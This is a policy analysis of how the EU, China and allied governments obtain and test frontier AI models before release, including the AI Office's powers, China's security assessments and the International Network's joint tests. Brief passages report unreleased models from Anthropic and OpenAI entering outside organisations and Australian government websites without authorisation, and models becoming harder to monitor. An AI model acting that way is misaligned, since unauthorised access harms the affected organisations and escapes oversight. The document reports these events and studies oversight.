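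Internal use is another grey area, because a company may run an unreleased model for months to write its code or do its research. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and then sells that system or puts it into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk.

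The act's definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use of it in the EU. A laboratory that let its engineers in Dublin work with an unreleased frontier model might therefore make the model subject to the act. This argument would not apply to a model used only by staff in San Francisco.

### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Soares reports that the requests covered protection against security threats, independent outside testing, and monitoring after launch.

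After the summer's accidents at Hugging Face and at three organisations that an Anthropic model had entered without permission, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". A Commission official partly agreed, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Covering escapes is a sensible aim for a safety law, but it fits poorly with a statute that depends on whether someone has put a product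 on the market. It also means the government would step in after the damage, which early access is supposed to prevent.

In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents and how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That month, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU in an open letter to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They argued that the toughest duties rely on developers' own accounts of themselves, and that the EU needs its own means of checking. No Article 92 evaluation had become public by early December.

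The AI Office may lack the staff to carry out many evaluations. About 40 people work in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Christoph notes that a report by the policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

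Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. This would let the EU see models during development, which current law does not clearly provide for. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'* (2026) supports access but argues that it isn't enough, because developers still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. It calls for developers to disclose those decisions in a common public format. The argument applies particularly to the model reports, since two companies could report passing their own evaluations after setting very different standards.

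### How the EU got Mythos

In the spring of 2026, the Commission could not yet compel developers to give it access to their models. Its legal case for access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have been doubtful in any event, because the model was not on general sale. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model that spring, but Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesperson responded that the AI Office would make sure it received Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August.

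Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, Anthropic told them it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, the company's programme for selected defenders, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (1 June 2026).

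Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, though many people took the offer for a completed deal. The Commission confirmed only "productive meetings" about possible future access (Reuters, *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*, 2026). A source told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree on terms and on a secure way to use the model (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

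Eleven days after the offer became public, the US Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, took this as a warning about European dependence on American technology. The controls lasted 18 days, so they can't directly explain most of the wait. They may have made both sides more cautious afterwards, but there is no public evidence of that.

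According to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026), Brussels announced on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, and the agency had already begun testing it. Selected partners had by then been using the model for three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

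ENISA received access about five weeks after the AI Office gained its powers, so the prospect of a formal demand may have helped. But ENISA advises on cybersecurity and does not enforce the AI Act, and no report mentions an Article 92 request. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic consented and the two sides took a long time to agree on security.

The Commission would have had a better legal argument for access to Mythos 5 than to Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5. If Anthropic sold Fable 5 in Europe, the AI Office could have opened an evaluation of it after 2 August and asked for a version without the safeguards, which would have been close to Mythos 5. It could not have done the same for Mythos Preview, which had no public counterpart. A developer can therefore keep a model away from the AI Office, at least for a while, by not putting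 it on the European market.

### China's assessment before a public launch

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 17 covers services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which officials interpret to include almost any general chatbot. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator requires a completed filing before a service opens to the public, although Article 17 does not explicitly require providers to wait for a decision.

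The developer first tests the model or hires an assessor to test it, then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. The application includes the assessment report, the terms of service, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The developer also supplies accounts so that officials can question the model themselves. If the provincial office is satisfied, the file goes to the national regulator for further review.

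The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had tested models from ByteDance, Alibaba, the start-up Moonshot and others by asking the models large batches of questions. Some developers went back and forth with the regulator for months. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process, according to the regulator.

A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued in February 2024, set out what the assessment should measure:

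| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

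A developer could pass the second-to-last test by making the model refuse all questions about politics, but the model would then fail the last test, which includes ordinary questions about China's history, culture and political system. To pass both, the model has to distinguish forbidden questions from permitted ones on the same subject.

The document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers political content, such as calls to overthrow the state or harm national unity. The others cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The document also urges developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. A model that can break into a company network could still get full marks, and the required tests would not alert the regulator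 to that ability.

Article 19 of the measures also requires a provider under inspection to explain where its training data came from, how much there was and how its algorithms work, and to give inspectors the technical help they need. This could in principle support a much deeper examination than the questions in the filing process. Unlike the EU's July regulation, the published rules don't list weights or internal access.

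The measures do not apply to a company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Such a developer can therefore train a model, use it internally and sell it abroad without a filing. A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

The measures also don't mention the publication of weights. A Chinese developer that opens a chatbot to the public has to file it, but the measures don't require a filing to put the underlying model online for anyone to download. A developer with a business in China would still be unwise to publish a model the regulator had told it to keep back, but because of political pressure rather than any duty in the measures.

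Later changes have extended the system without changing its basic design. A national standard based on the 2024 document took effect on 1 November 2025. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time and commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it does not require developers to hand over unreleased models. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, which would require new security assessments when a service launches or reaches a million registered users. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, does cover loss of control and help with weapons, but it is only guidance, and developers can pass a filing without following it.

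### Early notice or early testing

The order of events is nearly reversed in the two systems. A developer might plan a large model in January, finish training it in July and want to open a chatbot in October. In the EU, it would notify the Commission in January and send its safety framework soon afterwards. The Commission would get the model report in about October, and probably could not insist on using the model before then. In China, the regulator might not hear about the model until the summer, but its staff would test it with questions in August or September, and the October opening would depend on the result.

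| | European Union | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First notice | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the computing threshold | When the developer applies to open a public service |
| Earliest right to test | Probably from launch on the EU market | Before the service opens |
| Deepest access in the published rules | Weights, source code, hosting computers and staff-level access | Test accounts, training data details and technical help during inspections |
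| Main purpose | Preventing large-scale harm | Controlling what the public sees |
| Main gaps | Models in development or not on the EU market; purely military uses | Internal use, research, services abroad and published weights |

China's version is closer to a licence. It shows that a government can test hundreds of AI services before launch if it is willing to make companies wait, but the same process might not work for dangerous capabilities. Checking 1,000 answers for forbidden content is fairly quick, and officials can reuse the method for each new chatbot, whereas testing an agent's hacking ability can take weeks. If the EU tested before launch, as China does, but kept its own aims, it would need many more testers or would delay launches for much longer.

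The EU has better legal tools than China for that kind of testing, but it has not publicly used the strongest of them. China has used its system routinely since 2023, but for a purpose that gives other governments little information about safety. American researchers who want to know whether a Chinese model can help with hacking have to test it themselves, as the US and British institutes did with Kimi K3.

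Both systems also depend on companies wanting customers in the EU or China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so the filing rules give the Chinese government no access to their models. The EU had the same difficulty with Mythos Preview.

Publishing a model's weights weakens the connection further. A Chinese developer can release a powerful model for download without filing it in China, and Europeans can run it the same day. The AI Act still applies if the model counts as being on the EU market, and the Commission could fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model, but this would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

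## Other allied governments and the International Network

There is little public evidence that any government outside the United States, Britain and the EU tests American frontier models before release. Japan is the most likely exception, because Anthropic has mentioned "early access" when describing its work with the Japanese institute and two other institutes. Most allied governments have non-binding agreements to exchange research and testing methods. In June 2026, several of them also got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview to defend their own networks, about eight weeks after the first companies did.

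| Country | Testing body | Agreements with developers | Agreements with other governments | Known access to models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Anthropic (2025); reportedly OpenAI | UK, US | Mythos Preview for defence; early testing unclear |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) | US | OpenAI's cyber programme for governments |
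| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | OpenAI has shared "protocols" | UK, Australia | Mythos Preview for defence |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Anthropic (2026) | Canada, UK | Mythos Preview for defence; early testing unclear |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Unclear | UK | None documented before release |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Unclear | Unclear | None documented before release |
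| France | INESIA | Mistral AI, for the armed forces | UK, Germany | None documented before release |
| Germany | German AI Safety and Security Institute | None documented | UK, France | None documented before release |

### Mythos as a tool for defence

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said her government and several Japanese financial institutions were among them (Jiji Press, *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*, 2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters the same day that the federal government had joined (Global News, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency, welcomed the access (Information Age).

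A Financial Times report, relayed in The Australia Today's *Australian organisations get access to Anthropic’s restricted AI model*, described a wider group with access: the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), NATO, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The report was premature about ENISA, which had only been offered access at that point.

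These governments had pre-release access, since the public could not use Mythos Preview, but they were using a finished model to search their own software for flaws. A testing institute also needs a version without safeguards and enough time before launch for the developer to fix any problems it finds. The public accounts of Glasswing don't suggest that the new members got either.

Australian agencies also had to wait for access to the model. In the weeks after Anthropic announced it in April, Australian cyber officials and financial regulators warned local organisations to strengthen their defences. Anthropic had reportedly briefed Australian agencies by then but had not given them the model, so officials issued these warnings without being able to examine it.

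American policy probably affected the timing. The White House had opposed a smaller expansion of the programme in the spring. By early May the president's chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director had become more involved in decisions about Mythos, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). When news came on 22 May that Japan would get the model within two weeks, officials linked this to US plans, according to The Nation Thailand's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026). Ten days after Anthropic announced the expansion, the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from the newer Mythos 5, so allied governments could have one version of a model and lose the right to the next within a fortnight.

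### Japan and South Korea

Japan's institute investigates AI safety, examines evaluation methods and helps create standards, according to Japan AISI (2026). It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The summary in Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) describes an exchange of information and best practices on how companies can evaluate their models' abilities, limitations and risks, but does not mention access to models.

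When Anthropic signed an agreement with Australia in April 2026, it said the deal mirrored its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, "where early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments form an independent view of frontier AI. This could mean that all three institutes get early access, or that Japan gets only technical information. The Japanese summary fits the second reading better, though the private terms could give Japan more.

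Japan's agreements with other governments are about methods too. The UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* commits the two countries' institutes to working together on the science of evaluation. In October 2025, the United States signed technology deals with Japan and South Korea that included cooperation between CAISI and their institutes, mainly on measurement and standards.

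South Korea has moved quickly to sign agreements with American developers. Its AI Safety Institute, part of a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications, signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 16 June 2026. The two will share evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields, according to Digital Today, and exchange technical information to develop tests suited to Korea, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI had already reached security agreements with the United States, Britain and Japan, according to a Korea Times report reposted by ThreatCluster as *Korea Joins AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026).

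The science ministry signed a separate memorandum with Anthropic that month. Digital Today (2026) reported that it covers the effect of AI on cyberattacks and defence, and testing whether AI agents can be made to misbehave. Anthropic says it will also work with the institute to evaluate the safety of its models in Korean. Korean testers can help a lot with this, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Korean. But they could do this work on a model that is already public, and neither account says they will get access before release.

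South Korea was the third country to join GTAC, OpenAI's programme that gives governments access to its cyber tools for defence, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*. In late May, South Korea was still trying to join Project Glasswing.

The first evaluation published by South Korea's institute, in December 2025, was of a Korean model, Kanana Essence 1.5, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*. A government can more easily get a model from a company in its own country, as the Bletchley statement assumed in 2023.

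South Korea also regulates frontier developers through its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the science ministry, which can investigate suspected breaches and inspect documents. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for a company the size of OpenAI. The act does not require developers to submit unreleased models or wait for approval, so the institute still needs a company's consent to test one.

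### Canada and Australia

Canada's institute is part of the federal industry department and works through the country's academic AI centres. One of its two research streams funds projects that researchers propose, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. This design suits the study of AI safety but is poor for handling a secret model, because the researchers are spread across several institutions.

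In April 2026 Solomon said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was preparing a report on them, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The word suggests written procedures, which would show how OpenAI says it handles risks. The institute would need access to a model to check whether the procedures work.

The Australian Government (2026) has published the full text of its memorandum with Anthropic, signed on 1 April 2026. The memorandum provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute. It has no legal effect and does not mention access to models. Anthropic announced that it will also take part in "joint safety and security evaluations", which the memorandum does not mention. The memorandum allows for separate arrangements, so both descriptions could be accurate.

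The assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, has since gone further, saying in a speech that the institute was "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI" and testing the most powerful models. He could have meant unreleased models, but the description would also fit tests on public ones.

Australia has a particular reason to want earlier access, because unreleased models have already affected it before its government had a chance to test them. In June 2026, OpenAI models still in internal training and evaluation got into Australian government websites without authorisation, including a service that reports Medicare statistics. OpenAI apologised in September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

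On 10 November the Australian government announced six planned safety and security duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country, with a regulator and significant penalties. It set no date for the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Until a law passes, Australia has to negotiate with developers for access. The United States Studies Centre, a think tank in Sydney, proposes memoranda in which American developers commit to terms of access. It also wants Australia to allow American data centres only if their owners guarantee access to AI. Australia has more bargaining power than most allies because it has land and energy that developers need for their computers.

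### What the UK-Australia memorandum promises and omits

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and Charlton were due to sign a memorandum of understanding in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the memorandum aims to share information about new AI capabilities, risks and testing practices, to conduct joint research, and to support the International Network. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the memorandum will "open the door to staff exchanges" between the two institutes.

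Neither summary mentions sharing models, jointly testing an unreleased model, or getting a developer's permission to do either. The 2024 US-UK agreement did include sharing access to models between the two institutes.

Australia made a similar agreement with Canada two months earlier. The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) covers areas including joint research and staff exchanges. It creates no legal rights or obligations and requires no extra spending. Either side can leave with six months' notice. The memorandum does not authorise the exchange of classified information, and it leaves intellectual property to separate contracts, such as nondisclosure agreements. The governments had 30 days to name the officials in charge and 180 days to agree on a work plan.

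Suppose OpenAI gives Britain's institute an unreleased model, and the testers find that it can break into a control system that Australian power stations use. Under the May memorandum, they could warn their Australian colleagues if their terms with OpenAI allowed it and British officials had not classified the finding. They could also explain how they ran the test, but the Australians could not repeat it on the model unless OpenAI agreed. A staff exchange might not help either, because the British institute limits each company's information to a named list of people.

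A warning like that could still be very useful, because the power stations could patch their systems before the model's launch even if the Australian government had no access to it. But Australia would depend on British testers thinking to check equipment that Britain might not use.

### Germany's new institute

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create a German AI Safety and Security Institute, and the government formally announced it on 31 August. For now it is a "virtual" body in Berlin that draws on the Federal Office for Information Security for security and the Federal Network Agency for safety. The institute started by looking at how advanced models affect cybersecurity and is due to take on more subjects and staff.

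The choice of parent agencies for Germany's institute could make access harder to get. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) points out that both agencies have enforcement powers. A developer might tell the institute about a model's weaknesses in confidence, and the Federal Network Agency might then use them to ask the European Commission to act against the company. The government has said the institute will not regulate, but the paper recommends a stricter separation, in which the agencies see only general findings that do not identify a developer.

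They also suggest making the institute a state-owned company so that it could pay more than the civil service and move money between years. The proposed budgets range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, similar to the £66 million they cite for Britain's institute. Until Germany has built its own capacity, they write, it will depend heavily on what foreign institutes are willing to share.

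Under the German-British Chamber of Industry and Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, Germany and the UK will share evaluation practice, align their research priorities and exchange expertise. The statement does not provide for sharing models. Germany's institute has also agreed to cooperate with its French counterpart, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*.

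### France, Singapore and India

France's institute, INESIA, brings together existing state bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. Britain's institute began working with Inria in February 2024. Unlike the other seven countries, France has armed forces that can test a domestic developer's models under contract, those of Mistral AI, but this doesn't give it access to the stronger American models.

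Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University and signed a cooperation agreement with Britain in November 2024. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners. No public document shows that either institute or INESIA has tested an American model before release. This is weak evidence that they haven't, because these institutes write mostly about methods and developers usually keep early access confidential.

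Germany and France, as EU members, may eventually benefit from the AI Office's powers to examine models, but those powers belong to the Commission and don't give a national institute its own copy of any model.

### How the International Network works

The International Network grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where governments said they wanted their AI institutes to cooperate. It held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany is not a separate member. India is not a member either, although it hosted a summit in February 2026 at which the Network planned to meet.

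The Network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They dropped "Safety" from the name, as the American and British institutes had already done. The new name also describes the Network more accurately, because it works on how to measure AI models and has no power to approve them.

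Britain became the International Network's coordinator for 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members agreed in San Diego that testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, publish enough for others to repeat it, and check the records for faults. The members had not agreed on how much to publish when a method could help someone misuse a model, or on how to test a complete AI system with its tools attached.

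The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide explains to outside testers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full ability and make results comparable. Testing firms in Kenya and London could follow it equally easily, but it doesn't help them get access to models that developers have not released.

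### The joint tests

The Network's members ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries could run the same evaluation and trust each other's results.

| Test | Participants | Models | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Led by the US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, already public | General knowledge, invented facts, several languages |
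| February 2025 | Led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea | Two models with public weights | Safety rules in ten languages |
| July 2025 | The same nine members | A mixture of open and closed models | Agents: leaks of private information, fraud, hacking |

The first test measured general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model stuck to a given text or made things up. Small differences in how the institutes set up the tests changed the scores. This is a serious problem for any plan to divide the work between countries, because if Singapore and Britain report different results, officials need to know whether the difference came from the model's behavior or from how it was tested.

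The February test covered English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with jailbreak attempts. They ran the prompts on both models, then had another AI model and human speakers grade the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and the automated grader was more reliable in some languages than in others. The participants also found that literal translation wasn't enough. A question about stealing someone's identity number, for instance, has to refer to a kind of number used in the relevant country.

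Australia drew on researchers from five organisations for this test, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), which does not list the United States among the participants. The test took place just as the Trump administration was taking over the American institute, which may explain the absence.

In the July test, Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and focused on how to test agents properly, so the results are weak evidence of which models were dangerous. No public account describes any of the models as unreleased. The Australian Government lists the same three subjects (foundation models, languages and agents) among the tests it has joined.

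### Why members share methods more readily than models

An institute can share its own test questions with anyone, but it needs the developer's permission to share an unreleased model, because the developer owns the model and chose which institute would receive it. Sharing it with the other nine members of the Network would require nine more permissions. One of the ten members is the European Union, so a developer that gave a model to the whole Network would be giving it to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, which can fine the company.

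Relying on companies' consent also affects what institutes are willing to publish. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, warns that an institute that criticises a company too strongly could lose access to its next model. An institute that shared damaging findings with foreign governments would run the same risk.

Secrecy limits sharing too. In a paper for the Network, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for details that could help attackers, such as test questions on biological weapons or hacking. Governments most want early warning on those same subjects. The Five Eyes countries have long-standing arrangements for exchanging classified material, but six of the Network's ten members are outside that alliance.

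The members also differ greatly in what they can do with a model. Canada's institute started with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of the British institute's annual budget. A single attempt at one of Britain's simulated networks can use 100 million tokens, and a tester also needs secure computers and specialists who can interpret the results. INESIA advises testers with little money to begin with light tests and go deeper only if those show something. That works well for a public model, which testers can return to later, but a tester who has an unreleased model for two weeks may not get the chance to run deeper tests.

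The United States is a member of the Network and home to most of the developers. NIST (2026) said in February that CAISI would use the Network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement. Shared testing methods serve those interests because American companies would rather face one set of tests than ten. Sharing the models, however, would give up a head start that the White House has tried to protect even from Britain. The White House dropped its September request within weeks, but a smaller ally could hardly expect better treatment than Britain, which has the strongest testing institute outside the United States.

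Some allies have responded by moving closer to Britain. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said in April 2026 that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work after it tested Mythos, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners. They can learn a lot from British testers, but their early warning about a model depends on Britain keeping its access.

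The case for sharing unreleased models is strongest for language tests. British and American testers can't easily judge whether a safeguard works in Korean or Kiswahili, and a developer can fix a gap more easily before launch than after. The security risk would also be fairly low, since testers could send prompts to the developer's servers without holding the weights. South Korea's agreement with Anthropic already covers this kind of testing, so the company would only have to let it begin earlier.

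## Bilateral and multilateral access compared

Nearly all pre-release access has been bilateral, with one developer giving a model to one government. Even when Britain and the United States tested the same model, each got it from the developer. No group of countries, including the International Network, is known to test unreleased models through a shared scheme. The EU comes closest, because one of its bodies can get a model on behalf of 27 countries.

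The multilateral column below is therefore partly a forecast.

| Criterion | Bilateral access | Multilateral access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Quick once a developer trusts the tester, though a first deal can take months | Slow to set up, possibly quick afterwards |
| Technical depth | Models without safeguards, filter scores and regular contact with engineers | Untried; may sink to what the least trusted member can see |
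| Protection of secrets | Few people per tester, but each new tester adds a risk | Fewer places to guard, each a bigger target |
| States served | Two regularly, a few others occasionally | All members, at least through shared results |
| Duplicated work | High | Low, but a mistake may go unnoticed |
| Bargaining power | Strong for the United States, weak for most others | Stronger for small states if they act together |
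| Ease of withdrawal | Either side can stop quietly | Slower and more visible |
| Credibility to outsiders | Depends on one government's reputation | Higher if the scheme publishes its results |

### The case for separate deals

Bilateral testing has a record of finding flaws in time for developers to fix them. According to Hurel and colleagues, Britain's AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its weekly meetings with OpenAI in 2025 worked because the two teams could agree on the next experiment without consulting anyone else. If ten governments had to approve each change of plan, the developer might launch the model before they finished testing it.

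Secrets are also easier to keep between two parties. A company can check one institute's security and agree on a list of named staff. Some tests, such as American tests that draw on secret nuclear weapons data, cannot include foreigners. A multilateral scheme would have to leave those tests out or let one member run them alone.

The speed and depth of bilateral access come from a long relationship, which most governments don't have. ENISA needed about five months of talks to get one model from one company. A bilateral deal also gives little protection against interference by a third party. In autumn 2026 the White House interrupted Britain's access with a request to two companies, and Britain had no partners whose access was also at stake.

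Separate deals can also leave developers exposed to government pressure. RUSI argues that, without a common standard, each laboratory negotiates alone and governments can put pressure on one firm at a time. A shared standard would give a company more political weight to resist that pressure, but would not remove it. Anthropic might have found it easier to object to the June export controls if every developer had been working under the same published rules, though it would still have had to obey the letter.

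### The case for a shared scheme

Most countries will never have a testing institute that a frontier developer wants to work with. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue on AI in July 2026 had never taken part in any discussion on the subject, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Their banks and hospitals face the same hacking tools that American ones do. Without a shared scheme, these countries would realistically have to wait for whatever the US or British government decides to publish.

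A group of governments would also have more bargaining power. A developer can refuse a request from one small market without losing much, but not a request from twenty acting together. President Emmanuel Macron of France has suggested making agreement to common safety principles a condition of market access, allAfrica reports. That threat would work only if governments were willing to deny their own citizens a model that people elsewhere were using.

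Outsiders have more reason to believe a test result when more governments endorse it. When the American and British institutes reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the best American models, a sceptic in Beijing could question the finding because of who had done the testing. A finding also signed by Kenya, Singapore and France would be harder to dismiss. This advantage disappears if the governments keep their findings secret.

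RUSI also appeals to American interests, arguing that countries that can lose access to a model overnight will turn to models they can download and keep, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. The risk is plausible, but it is mainly a reason to provide reliable access after release. A Kenyan bank choosing a model probably cares more about whether the service will still work next year than about who tested the model before release.

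The main objection to a shared scheme is that the United States, where most of the models are, has not agreed to one. A single Commerce Department letter could end access for ten governments with a treaty, just as it could for one government. Membership is also difficult, because American officials would be unlikely to share an unreleased hacking tool with a body that included China, but many countries would see a body without China as an American alliance.

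Multilateral agreements are harder to leave than bilateral ones. A state leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. A similar clause would have forced Anthropic to tell every member why it was holding back Mythos 5.1, instead of saying nothing. The drawback is that rules that are hard to leave are often hard to change too, and test methods from 2024 are already out of date.

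### An illustrative example: ten governments and five developers

If ten governments each wanted early access to the models of the same five developers, separate deals would require 50 agreements (10 × 5). Under a common scheme, each government and each developer would sign the same text once, which would require 15 accessions (10 + 5). If each pair of governments also made a separate agreement to share results, they would need another 45 agreements.

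The saving depends on the number of participants. With two governments and three developers, roughly the present situation, there would be six bilateral agreements or five accessions to a common one. That may be one reason nobody has made much effort to build a common scheme. Counting signatures also makes the multilateral option look easier than it is, because fifteen parties have to accept one text and any of them could hold it up, whereas if one of the 50 bilateral negotiations fails, the other 49 can go ahead.

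Now suppose that each tester has a 2% chance of leaking a given model, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n testers is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^n.

The chance of at least one leak is 2% with one tester and about 18% with ten. The result is sensitive to the leak rate, as the table shows.

| Chance that one tester leaks | One tester | Three testers | Ten testers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
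| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |

The comparison depends just as much on the testers' risks being independent. If all ten testers reached the model through the same contractor, a break-in there would affect them all, and the total risk from that cause would stay near 2%. A single shared tester might also be riskier than an ordinary one, because spies would concentrate on it. Even so, its risk would have to rise ninefold to match the combined risk of ten separate testers.

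The developer can also leak the model. If the chance of that is 10%, one tester raises the total risk of a leak to about 12%, and ten raise it to about 26%. Testers account for a smaller share of that risk when the developer's own security is weaker.

Time is the third part of the example. If each test takes ten days, ten testers could all finish in ten days by working at once, provided that the developer has enough computing power and engineers to support them. Working in turn, they would take 100 days, and only three tests would fit into the 30 days that the American order allows. Testers would need to take turns mainly if one government insisted on going first, or if the developer wanted to fix the flaws from one test before starting the next. If the Americans took the first ten days and the other nine governments then worked in parallel, everyone would finish in 20 days.

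On these figures, one shared tester looks best. It has the lowest risk of a leak, and it could spend all 30 days on one long examination, which matters for testing agents. It would also save computing power, because ten institutes would not each repeat the same long tests.

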